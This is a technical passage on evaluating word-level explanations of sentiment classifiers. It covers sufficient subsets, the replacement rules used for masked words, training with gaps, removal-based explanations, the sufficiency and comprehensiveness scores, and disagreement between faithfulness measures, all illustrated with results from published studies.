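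Another, simpler reason to distrust a short set for a sentiment prompt is that the prompt itself may favour one label. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few labelled reviews as examples and then "N/A" in place of a new review. The model rated this as 61.8 percent positive. With that prompt, a meaningless word may seem sufficient for a positive label only because the model already favours that label. The paper corrects for this by measuring the output on inputs without content and rescaling the probabilities so that both labels are equally likely for those inputs.

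None of these experiments removed words from reviews one at a time until a current model's sentiment label changed. Such a test would be easy to run, and it should let the model answer "cannot tell". If the model still labelled a review positive when only "the" remained, it would have the fault that Feng and colleagues described. The same label would be a reasonable guess if the remaining word were "superb".

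## Where the views part: what stands in for the missing words

To test whether a few words of a review are enough to produce the model's label, a researcher keeps those words, replaces the rest and runs the model on the result. If the label stays the same, the replacement may have contributed to it. If the label changes, the kept words may have been too weak, or the model may have handled the altered text badly because it is unlike the texts in its training data (an out-of-distribution input). Supporters of anchors, sufficient input subsets and formal proofs disagree mainly about what should replace the missing words.

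### Six replacements

| What replaces the other words | Question about the kept words | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | Would a text of only these words get the label? | Words that were far apart become neighbours |
| A mask symbol | Do they keep the label when the rest is unknown? | The model may never have learned to classify a mostly masked review |
| The average embedding | Do they keep it when every other word is average? | No real word has this embedding, and it may favour one label |
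| Random words | Do they keep it in most arbitrary surroundings? | The text is often gibberish, and some random words express opinions |
| Words proposed by a language model | Do they keep it in other plausible wordings? | The language model may put the missing opinion back |
| The worst allowed words | Can any allowed wording change the label? | One freak replacement decides the result |

Deletion can mislead even when the result is good English. Deleting every word except "not" and "bad" from "The film is not long but it is bad" leaves "not bad", which is praise. Masking the deleted words instead would leave four gaps between "not" and "bad".

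BERT's original training included the mask symbol, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) reports that models of this type usually train with only 12 or 15 percent of the words masked. A test that keeps only three words of a 100-word review masks 97 percent of it. The models may also lose the ability to handle the symbol when they are later trained to classify complete reviews.

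Words proposed by a language model give the most natural texts. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use them to measure the importance of a single word. BERT estimates how likely each word w in its vocabulary V is to fill the gap at position i, and the method averages the classifier's outputs accordingly:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w \in V} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\; p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

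A word's importance depends on how far the classifier's average output, weighted by the probability of each replacement word, lies from its output for the original text. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found that this measure can miss words that are easy to predict. In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.98. Suppose the classifier's output were 0.9 with "stepping" and 0.1 with any other word. The average would still be 0.88, so "stepping" would look unimportant although the prediction depends on it. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's last layer three times, the importance of "stepping" stayed near zero each time. A sufficiency test could have the opposite problem, crediting the kept words for a missing word of praise that the language model restores.

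Pham and colleagues also found that explanation methods score better when the test replaces words by the same rule they use. They removed the words each method ranked most important from sentences in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and measured how much of the classifier's confidence was left, so lower scores are better. When the test deleted words, ranking them by deletion scored 0.424 and input marginalization scored 0.473. When the test replaced words with BERT's proposals, marginalization did better, scoring 0.492 to deletion's 0.507.

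Deleting words can confuse the classifier, and this is a bigger problem when testing sufficiency than necessity, because a test of sufficiency changes nearly all the words while a test of necessity usually changes one. Deleting one word lowered the classifier's accuracy on the Treebank by 3.5 points, and deleting about half the words lowered it by 16.4, though some of the larger drop reflects lost information rather than confusion.

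### What is wrong with unfamiliar input

A common objection to these tests is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the text was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this form of the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for one trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the output to change, and that asking what would have happened if the model had been familiar with such texts means asking about a different model.

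Hase and colleagues' own objection is that readers assume an explanation reflects what the model learned from its training data, and some explanations don't. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and a researcher explains each prediction by comparing it with the model's output for the mask symbol. The dictionary contains no masks, so that output depends largely on factors such as the random numbers used to start training. A second model trained on the same dictionary could get different explanations. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned" because people take them to reflect what the model learned.

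They trained BERT and RoBERTa on the Treebank and on SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs, using ten random starting points each, to find out which replacements are most familiar to a model. They then hid a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words and measured accuracy, assuming that a smaller drop means a more familiar input. They compared deleting the words, replacing them with the mask symbol, with an embedding of zeros or with BERT's proposals, and blocking attention to them. In attention, the network updates its representation of each word using the others, so blocking attention to the hidden words makes the network ignore them while the rest keep their positions.

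Replacing the missing words with the mask symbol and blocking attention to them worked best. On the Treebank, BERT was up to 10.5 points less accurate with zeros than with masks, and RoBERTa was up to 4.7 points less accurate with deletion than with blocked attention. Filling the gaps with words proposed by BERT was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

This last result doesn't show that natural replacements confuse a model more than masks do. For the other methods, Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random choices of hidden words, but for BERT's proposals they used only one, because the method is slow. A natural replacement can also change the opinion in the text. If BERT completes "a ___ plot" with "dull", a classifier that now outputs "negative" may be right about the new text, but the test counts that output as an error.

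### Training with gaps

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well. For every training text, they added a copy with the same label and only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its words, chosen at random. On SNLI, this raised BERT's accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly removed the differences between the replacement methods. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and from 92.9 to 92.4 percent on the Treebank.

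Feng and colleagues trained models to be unsure about all the texts that input reduction produced. Here the fragments keep their true labels, so a model can learn how much evidence each one contains, staying confident about "superb" while becoming unsure about "the".

Hase and colleagues then looked for the words that best preserve a model's confidence. The table shows how many percentage points of confidence BERT lost, on average, when it received only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of a sentence. They used the 500 shortest sentences in the Treebank's test data, which have about ten words each. A negative number means confidence rose.

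| How the words were found | Ordinary model | Model trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.98 | 5.92 |
| Anchors | 3.44 | 17.69 |
| Random search | −0.91 | 2.70 |
| Parallel local search | −0.91 | 2.68 |
| Trying every set | −0.91 | 2.68 |

On short movie reviews, the best sets worked a little less well on the model trained with gaps, but one to about five words still preserved nearly all its confidence. On SNLI, the best method's loss of confidence rose from −1.65 to 14.16 points. Much of the apparent sufficiency of short sets on SNLI therefore seems to come from the ordinary model not being trained on fragments, while very little does on short movie reviews. This is some of the best evidence that a sentiment classifier's one-word sets are less suspect than those Feng and colleagues found for other tasks.

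Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random sets of words. It repeatedly tries swapping a kept word for a hidden one, accepting the swap only if the score improves. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times. For ten-word sentences, random search did practically as well, but on longer texts the swaps helped. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about passages of about 120 words, hiding the words that local search chose lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 72.8 points, compared with 55.8 for random search and 52.0 for LIME. No other method consistently beat random search. However, the comparison disadvantages LIME and Anchors because the searches, unlike them, directly optimise the score used to rank the methods.

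### Language models and incomplete contexts

A language model predicts each word it writes, and each prediction may depend on different earlier words. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) look for the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would predict the same next word. In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, GPT-2, a language model from 2019, needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

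In theory, the right prediction for a text with gaps is an average over everything that could fill them, as in input marginalization. With many gaps, this requires running the model far too many times, so researchers give it only the remaining words, and the output can be nonsense. When GPT-2 received only the word "the", at any position except the start of a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the".

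Vafa and colleagues therefore train the model a little further before they search, hiding random sets of earlier words and mixing these examples with complete texts. If this works, the model's output for a fragment comes close to the theoretical average. They checked this with an artificial language in which each string consists of 17 random zeros and ones, an equals sign, and whichever digit was more common. If a model receives only three of the digits and all are ones, the chance that ones are in the majority is 79 percent, and the model should be about that confident. A model trained only on complete strings did not account for this uncertainty, while one trained with gaps came close to the correct probabilities. Both were equally good on complete strings.

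The search starts with no words and keeps adding the one that most raises the probability of the target. Carter and colleagues avoided this direction because it can miss pairs such as "not" and "bad". But in 40 cases where Vafa and colleagues could check every possible set, their sets were on average only 1.2 times as long as the shortest. In a larger test, GPT-2 had to complete a pair such as Japan and Tokyo after an irrelevant sentence. The sets averaged 7.1 words, about half the length of the next best method's. Even after the extra training, 57 percent of the sets included a word from the irrelevant sentence, compared with at least 87 percent for other methods. These experiments covered language modelling and translation, so they don't show how well the method works for sentiment.

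### Whether it is still the same model

Training with gaps has the same drawback as sufficient subset training, because the explanations apply to the new model and not to a classifier already in use. Madsen and colleagues address this by training with gaps before the model goes into use, so that the model people explain is the one they rely on. They contrast this with an older approach that removes the supposedly important words from the training data and trains a new network to see how much worse it does, which gives a result about the new network, not the original one.

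In their version, half of each training batch consists of complete texts. In the other half, each text has a random share of its words masked, anywhere from none to all. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets, including the Treebank, and found no loss of accuracy on complete texts, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked texts had become familiar to the network. When every word is masked, only the length of the text is left, and a sensible model should do at least as well as always giving the most common label. RoBERTa fell short of this baseline with ordinary training but reached it when trained with masks. A statistical test then compared the network's internal values on masked texts with the values it normally produces. Bassan and colleagues object to random masking because it leaves open which words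 to mask and how many. Madsen and colleagues' test partly addresses this objection, since it covered words chosen by nine importance measures, at every level of masking. With few exceptions, it found nothing unusual about the masked texts for the network trained with masks. This doesn't prove that the texts were familiar, because the test can only detect unfamiliar inputs.

Two models can be equally accurate but use different words. Training on reviews with missing words rewards a model for using any cue that might be the only one left, so it may need fewer words than a model trained only on complete reviews. This doesn't matter if the model trained this way is the one that will be used. To explain an existing classifier through a retrained copy, one would have to compare the two models' labels and sufficient sets on each review.

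### Keeping the same amount of text

Most current language models are decoder-only, which means that they predict each word from the earlier ones and usually have no mask symbol. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, studied methods that give each word of a prompt a score between 0 and 1 for its importance. An existing test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the embeddings of the others with zeros. It then computes

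$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{X'})}{\Delta_0}$$

Here Δ_{X′} is the distance between the model's output probabilities for the altered text and for the original, and Δ₀ is the same distance for a text of only zeros. The result is 1 if the kept words fully reproduce the original output and 0 if they do no better than the all-zero text.

Huang and Chan noticed that a method can do well on this test simply by giving high scores, because more words then remain. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), random scores kept 80 words on average and got a result of 0.132, while three gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and got 0.087 to 0.089. The random scores therefore appeared to be better explanations than the gradient-based ones.

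Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words, π. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09, and another gives them 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Both rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.64 words on average and the second keeps 2.4. For π = 0.6, the correction takes the square root of the first method's scores, which makes them identical to the second's. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise the results as the area under the curve.

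They ran the corrected test on 2,000 IMDB reviews and 2,000 Treebank sentences, which Llama and Mistral (7 billion parameters) had to label "Positive" or "Negative".

| Model and data | Random scores | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDB | 0.551 | 0.603 |
| Llama, Treebank | 0.549 | 0.594 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.401 | 0.526 |
| Mistral, Treebank | 0.317 | 0.474 |

Random scores now came last in all four cases, as they should, but for Llama the best methods were only slightly ahead. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, three gradient methods did worse than random scores on IMDB. The methods did worse still in a reverse test, which removes the high-scoring words and measures how much the output changes. On the Treebank, random scores beat every method for Mistral and all but one for Llama.

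Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained, which is a problem for anyone hoping to explain a prediction with two or three words. The models may need the context, or the methods may rank the top words badly, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The zeros may also contribute to this result. Keeping the amount of text equal makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan concede that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text. They also did not search for short sufficient sets, which might do better than words picked by importance scores.

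### What would settle the matter

Training models on incomplete text from the start would remove most of the doubt about unfamiliar input. Researchers have used incomplete text only when adapting already trained models, mainly BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with little or no loss of accuracy. Madsen and colleagues leave the equivalent for decoder-only models to future work, but suggest a simpler option, which is to tell the model in the prompt that parts of the text are redacted.

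People who cannot retrain a model can still check whether several natural replacement rules give the same result. If the same words keep the label when the other words are masked, replaced at random or plausibly reworded, the result can't be due to any single replacement rule. Bassan and colleagues' results for BERT on IMDB are the closest to such a check. At least 86.9 percent of the sufficient input subsets must have kept the label both with masks and with random words. These subsets were about twenty times as long as the anchors, most of which failed the test with masks. When the search for anchors used similar words as replacements, only 23.4 percent of the anchors passed that test. Explanations thus seem to need more words to hold under several rules, although Bassan and colleagues searched under one rule at a time and did not look for the shortest sets that pass both tests.

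## Where the views part: whether sufficient words are the words the model used

Suppose that "superb" keeps the label of the four-word review under every reasonable replacement rule. This does not establish that the model labelled the review positive because of "superb". When the other words were present, the model may have used them instead of "superb" or together with it, and a sufficiency test does not rule out either possibility.

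This is a question of faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg described in 2020 as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A sufficient set shows what the model predicts from those words alone. The main dispute is whether it also shows how the model reached its prediction from the whole review.

### From the fragment to the full review

In the four-word review, {moving} passes the test, although it was "superb" that outweighed the complaints. The classifier does use "moving", which adds 1.2 points in the full review too. But someone who sees only this set will misjudge what the label depended on.

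A sufficient set can also hide how a classifier handles the words around it. One classifier might correctly interpret the double negative in "This show is never not funny", while another ignores both "never" and "not". Both would label the sentence positive, and {funny} would suffice for both. Running them on "This show is never funny" would tell them apart, but a reader who sees only {funny} has no reason to try that sentence.

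### Several sufficient sets for one label

If a review has several sufficient sets, the argument from "these words suffice" to "the label is due to these words" applies equally well to each. In the beer review with three sets, it would show that the high aroma score was due to "phenomenal", and also that it was due to the words about vanilla and bourbon. Both could be partly true, but neither can be the whole explanation.

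Whether every sufficient set contributes to the score depends on the model. In a weighted sum where "superb" and "moving" each suffice alone, both words add to the total. Now suppose a classifier takes the highest score of any pattern in the review, with 0.95 for "superb", 0.90 for "moving" and a threshold of 0.85. Either word still suffices alone, but only "superb" determines the score of the full review. "Moving" would matter only if "superb" were missing. The sufficient sets are {superb} and {moving} in both cases, so they don't show whether both words contributed to the score or only one did.

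Most search methods return only one or a few sets, so they also hide how many exist. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, both disks fail, or one disk and the processor fail. Someone who wants to prevent the next outage needs to know all of these causes, not just the one with the fewest failed parts.

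They tested several learning methods on logical formulas that had only 14 variables but an average of 18 minimal sufficient sets. A standard method with a reward for short sets found 1.3 of them, because it kept proposing the same short answer. Their own method, which rewards only sets that add something the other proposed sets do not cover, found 12.1. A long review could have far more than 18 minimal sets, so a single reported set may be one of many that would have worked equally well.

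### Classifiers that no input test can tell apart

Some differences between models would remain hidden even if one tried to answer these objections with more tests, by finding every sufficient set and trying many altered reviews. For example, a classifier might output "positive" when a review contains "superb" or both "well" and "acted". A programmer could write it in two ways. One version looks for "superb" first and stops if it finds it. The other looks for "well" and "acted" first, and checks for "superb" only if either is missing.

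Both versions give the same label to every possible text, so they have the same sufficient sets under every replacement rule. But if a review contains all three words, the version that checks for "superb" first stops before checking for "well" and "acted". The set {well, acted} is provably sufficient for that version's label, but the version did not use it. No test that only changes the text and records the label can detect this. Neural networks do not usually stop early, but two networks can also compute the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

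Two classifiers can also agree on real reviews and differ only on fragments. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built such pairs in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They took a BERT classifier for movie reviews and several methods that highlight the most important tenth of a review, then trained a second network to recognise whether an input was a complete review, only the highlighted words, or a review without them. The combined system returned the original classifier's output for complete reviews. It assigned the label full confidence when given only the highlighted words and zero confidence when given the remaining words.

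The combined system's F1 score on complete reviews stayed at 92.4, but the highlighted words now seemed far more important. Removing the words highlighted by the network's attention weights lowered the original classifier's confidence by 0.18 and the combined system's by 0.89. Even randomly highlighted words got better results with the combined system than LIME's words did with the original classifier. The system classified real reviews as before, so the improvement came entirely from how it treated fragments.

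Few people would build such a system except to make this point, but sufficient subset training and similar methods reward a model for giving a fragment the same label as the full review. A model could learn to do this without changing how it processes full reviews.

### A claim about inputs only

Defenders of sufficient sets can accept all of this, because they need not claim anything about a model's inner workings. The definitions of anchors, sufficient input subsets and robust explanations refer only to inputs and outputs. The two versions of the "superb" classifier always give the same label, so a user who cares only about labels can ignore the difference between them. Someone with only black-box access also could not check a stronger claim.

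This is a good defence of the definitions, but the researchers who proposed them often go further when they interpret their results. Carter and colleagues titled their paper *What made you do this?* and inferred from sufficient sets that one network relies more on general praise than another does. La Malfa and colleagues concluded from a proven set that a network treats "not" as a sign of a negative review. These claims about how the networks work may well be right, and more tests could support them, but sufficiency alone does not establish them.

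Readers also tend to infer more from a set of highlighted words than the definition guarantees. According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Jacovi and Goldberg later called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and proposed to complete it by requiring an explanation to be faithful to the causal chain that people attribute to it. One reader who sees "superb" and "moving" highlighted may imagine that the model picked out these words and based its label on them. Another may imagine that the model chose the label from the whole review and then picked out the words that best supported it, but a sufficiency test does not confirm either account.

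On this view, intending a modest claim is not enough, because readers will rely on the claim they think an explanation makes. For a sufficient set, the caption "these words alone would get the same label" would be accurate, but "positive because of these words" would not be unless someone had also checked what happens without them.

### Words whose removal flips the label

That check is the basis of an older definition, which is about necessity. Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), define an explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal changes the document's class. Let W be the set of words in document D and C the classifier. A set E of words from W is an explanation if

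$$C(D \setminus E) \neq C(D) \quad \text{and} \quad C(D \setminus E') = C(D) \ \text{ for every smaller set } E' \subset E$$

Removing a word here means removing all its occurrences. In the four-word review, {superb} is the only such removal set. Adding the word "wonderful", with a weight of 2.0, raises the total to 3.6 and changes both kinds of set:

| Review | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal removal sets |
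|---|---|---|
| original | {superb}, {moving} | {superb} |
| with "wonderful" added | {superb}, {wonderful}, {moving} | {superb, wonderful}, {superb, moving} |

Thus, when a review contains more praise, more single words are each enough to produce the label, but flipping the label requires removing more words. A short removal set suggests that the decision rests on little evidence, while a sufficient set can be short even when there is a lot of evidence.

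Martens and Provost's search first removes each word alone. If no single removal flips the class, it takes the word whose removal changed the score most and tries removing it together with each of the others. In the longer review it picks "superb", whose removal lowers the total to 1.1, and finds both removal sets in the next round. It never extends a set that already flips the class. The first set it finds always has the fewest words possible if the model is a weighted sum, but for other models a smaller set may exist. Garreau's (2023) related method, FRED, looks for the smallest set of words whose removal has the strongest influence on the prediction.

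Martens and Provost developed the method for companies that didn't want their advertisements on pages with adult content. They trained a linear classifier on web pages described by a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With removal sets of up to 30 words, the search explained 84 percent of the test pages, and the smallest set for a page averaged 15 words. The search found about 25 sets per page, although it stopped looking once it had ten. They take this as a sign that the pages contained much redundant evidence.

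Some pages contained so much evidence that no short removal set existed. Pages that the classifier wrongly labelled as adult had smaller sets than correctly labelled ones (9.2 words versus 15.3), so the mistakes tended to rest on less evidence. The removal sets also revealed several adult pages that people had wrongly marked as harmless and the classifier had labelled correctly. Other sets contained "welcome", which makes sense because the entry page of an adult site often welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

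Removal tests can also miss words the model used. In the review with "wonderful", removing any single word leaves the label unchanged, although the three words of praise clearly produced it. Philosophers call such cases overdetermined. Removing sets of words helps, but the set {superb, moving}, whose removal changes the label, leaves out "wonderful", which contributed more than "moving" did. Sufficient sets and removal sets give conditions for keeping and changing the label, respectively, and neither has to include every word the model used.

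### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness as scores

Most comparisons of explanation methods use graded scores for both properties instead of a yes or no. The standard definitions come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the selected words:

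$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it gets only the selected words, so lower values are better. Comprehensiveness measures how much it loses when those words are removed, so higher values are better. A set's comprehensiveness equals the sufficiency score of all the other words, so the words that a good explanation leaves out should do badly on their own. Carter and colleagues' third criterion has the same purpose.

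| Words selected | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| superb | −0.09 | 0.54 |
| moving | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| superb, moving | −0.14 | 0.72 |
| thin, dull | 0.72 | −0.14 |

In the four-word review, the two scores rank the sets in the same order. This is true of any weighted sum in which a blank has weight 0, because both scores improve as the total weight of the selected words rises. The scores can rank two sets differently only when words interact, as they do in neural networks.

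DeYoung and colleagues found a small disagreement of this kind on movie reviews. They ranked each review's words in four ways, selected the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, and averaged the scores. The table's last column shows how well each ranking put the words marked by people first.

| Ranking | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
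| Attention weights | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.417 |
| Gradients | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.058 | 0.259 |

Attention weights did better than gradients on sufficiency and worse on comprehensiveness, but the differences are too small to matter much. The last column is more striking, because LIME scored best on both measures but agreed with people hardly more than a random ranking did. Evidently, the words people find convincing can differ from the words that affect the model.

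Long reviews also make it easy to do well on sufficiency. On the movie reviews, Hsia and colleagues' original classifier had an average confidence of 85.8 percent in its label when given only the highlighted tenth of a review and 77.7 percent when given only the rest, so either part was nearly enough. Keeping only a random tenth lowered its confidence by 6 points, while keeping only the tenth with the highest attention weights lowered it by 11. If a random selection is almost sufficient, passing the test is weak evidence that a method has found the words that mattered.

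Hsia and colleagues also point out that each score's possible range depends on the model's confidence in its prediction on the full text. Comprehensiveness cannot exceed that confidence, and a fragment can raise the confidence only as far as 1. A very confident classifier therefore has more room to do well on comprehensiveness and less on sufficiency, which complicates comparisons between models.

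### A case where the two move in opposite directions

*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger disagreement in a study of language models that explain their own answers. The models had to give a label, copy the words from the input that supported it, and write a short explanation. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B judged how pairs of Hindi sentences relate to each other and explained its answers in either Hindi or English. The copied words were in Hindi either way.

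When Banerjee and colleagues masked the copied words, the label changed 71.9 percent of the time with Hindi explanations and 46.1 percent with English ones. When they masked everything else, the label stayed the same 25.3 percent of the time with Hindi explanations and 38.7 percent with English ones. Switching to English thus made the copied words less necessary and more sufficient, but hardly changed the model's accuracy.

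They interpret this combination as rationalisation after the fact, in which the words justify the label but the label does not depend on them. That is possible, but the same could happen if the sentences contained two pieces of evidence and the model used both but copied only one. With three labels, keeping the label 38.7 percent of the time is also not much better than guessing. The copied words were less necessary in the English condition, but they were not enough on their own to justify the label in either language.

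### Criteria that reverse the order

Shanklin and colleagues prove that such disagreements can be complete. They construct a model that has four input features, which could be words, and outputs 20 when all four are present. Adding a feature never lowers the output, so the example does not depend on anything like negation. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three explanations, each of which gives every feature an importance score.

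Besides sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which they apply to the two features with the highest scores, they use a measure called infidelity. It treats each score φⱼ as a prediction of how much the output falls when feature j is removed, and averages the squared errors:

$$\text{infidelity} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\big(\varphi_j - \text{fall}_j\big)^2$$

| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
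|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each of the three explanations is the best on one measure. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature is the worst on the other two measures. Its top two features alone produce an output of only 1, because the first feature has most of its effect in combination with the others. Any two of the measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders, although all three measures are supposed to test faithfulness.

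The example is artificial, so it shows that reversals can happen but not how common they are. Shanklin and colleagues mainly argue that when reversals occur, the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure. They rewrite eight existing measures in a common form and find that the measures differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. Calling an explanation "faithful" does not specify any of these choices. Highlighted words can mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it, and readers can judge the explanation's accuracy only once they know which is meant.

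They illustrate this with credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. A method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would divide the joint effect equally, giving the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice.

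If the notice is meant to help people improve an application or spot an error in their records, it leaves out the most useful information. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't always solve this. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one has no effect, so both would rank as having no effect. A review with repeated praise is overdetermined in the same way. The purpose of an explanation can therefore rule out some measures without determining which one to use.

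For text, the argument implies that different users need different sets. The owner of a blocked web page wants to know which words to remove, which is a question about necessity. A developer who suspects that one word can trigger a label on its own needs to test sufficiency, and neither user has to ask which set is faithful in general.

This answer does not fully settle the dispute, because Shanklin and colleagues consider only measures that compare a model's outputs for different inputs. They acknowledge another possible view, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation uses the words in it. The two versions of the "superb" classifier are a problem specifically for that view, and no choice among the eight measures can solve it.

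### What a sufficiency score measures

Kamp and colleagues trained models to attend to human-marked words by adding a second loss that penalised attention weights that did not match those words. These experiments also bear on what a sufficiency score measures. If a good score means that the marked words are informative, this training should help models most on datasets with good scores.

The training helped in about half the cases, with BERT improving on average on 6 of 14 tasks and ModernBERT on 8. The largest gain they single out was in recognising arguments about topics absent from the training data, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14 percent. Even the clearest correlation between the gains and the sufficiency scores, −0.49 for BERT, was based on only six datasets and far from statistically significant, though it was in the expected direction.

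Kamp and colleagues compared individual texts, taking the tenth with the worst sufficiency scores, where the model lost the most confidence without the surrounding words, and the tenth with the best. Contrary to their expectations, BERT's accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the texts with the worst scores, on the task where the training had helped it most. The difference was 75 points for GPT-Neo, 9 for Pythia and only 1 for ModernBERT. They suggest calling the score "contextual impact", after the effect of the surrounding words.

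This surprising result follows partly from the formula. Kamp and colleagues calculate the score for the correct label, so a model can lose a lot of confidence only if it started out confident in that label, in which case its prediction was usually right. Its confidence can rise sharply only if it started low, which usually means the prediction was wrong. The link between bad scores and right answers is therefore less informative than it looks. The new name still fits because the score is a difference between two outputs. A value near 0 can mean that the marked words carry all the evidence, or that the surrounding words carry the same evidence as the marked ones.

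### Evidence from inside the model

The code of the "superb" classifier shows which words it checks first. With a neural network, the closest equivalent is to look at its activations, the numbers it computes for each word at each layer, and to change some of them while it processes the full text. This avoids one weakness of word tests, since the model can receive a complete, ordinary review.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues did this for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), using open models that included GPT-2 and Pythia. They found that a single direction in the activations captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. A direction here is a fixed weighted combination of the activations, which gives each text a position on a scale. When they removed this direction from a model's activations as it classified sentences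 from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the model lost 76 percent of its accuracy above chance. A model that was right 90 percent of the time would fall to about 60 percent.

They also found that the models store sentiment at places that have no sentiment of their own, such as commas and names. Removing the direction only at commas reduced accuracy above chance by 36 percent. A comma therefore seems to hold a summary of the opinions before it, which later steps of the computation use.

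Part of the model's verdict passes through commas, which a good sufficient set would normally leave out because they express no opinion. The evidence may enter the model at "superb", but other positions also matter for how the model reaches the label. The finding also gives a specific reason to doubt that the model processes the full review the way it processes the fragment. Masking everything except "superb" removes the commas too, so the model has to reach the label without the places where it would normally store a summary, and it may do so by a partly different route.

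Internal explanations are not unique either. Tsui and colleagues also searched for small groups of components that are enough for Qwen3-1.7B, a 2025 language model, to answer multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The model has 476 components of the kinds they considered. To test a group, they kept its activations and replaced every other component's activations with those from a different question. The group passed if this changed the model's output by less than a fifth as much as replacing the activations of all the components did. This is a sufficiency test with a replacement rule, applied to parts of the network instead of words.

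The search found many different groups for the same subject. For three of the subjects, the results were as follows.

| Groups found | Median size | Components in at least one group | Components in every group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

A researcher who stopped after the first group would have described about 50 to 70 components as the mechanism behind the answers, although most of them were replaceable. The few that occur in every group are more likely to be necessary, but the search may have missed groups that work without them. The test also sometimes rejected a larger group that contained an accepted one, much as adding "dull" to the sufficient set "moving" makes it fail. The model was answering academic questions, and sentiment predictions might have fewer alternative groups.
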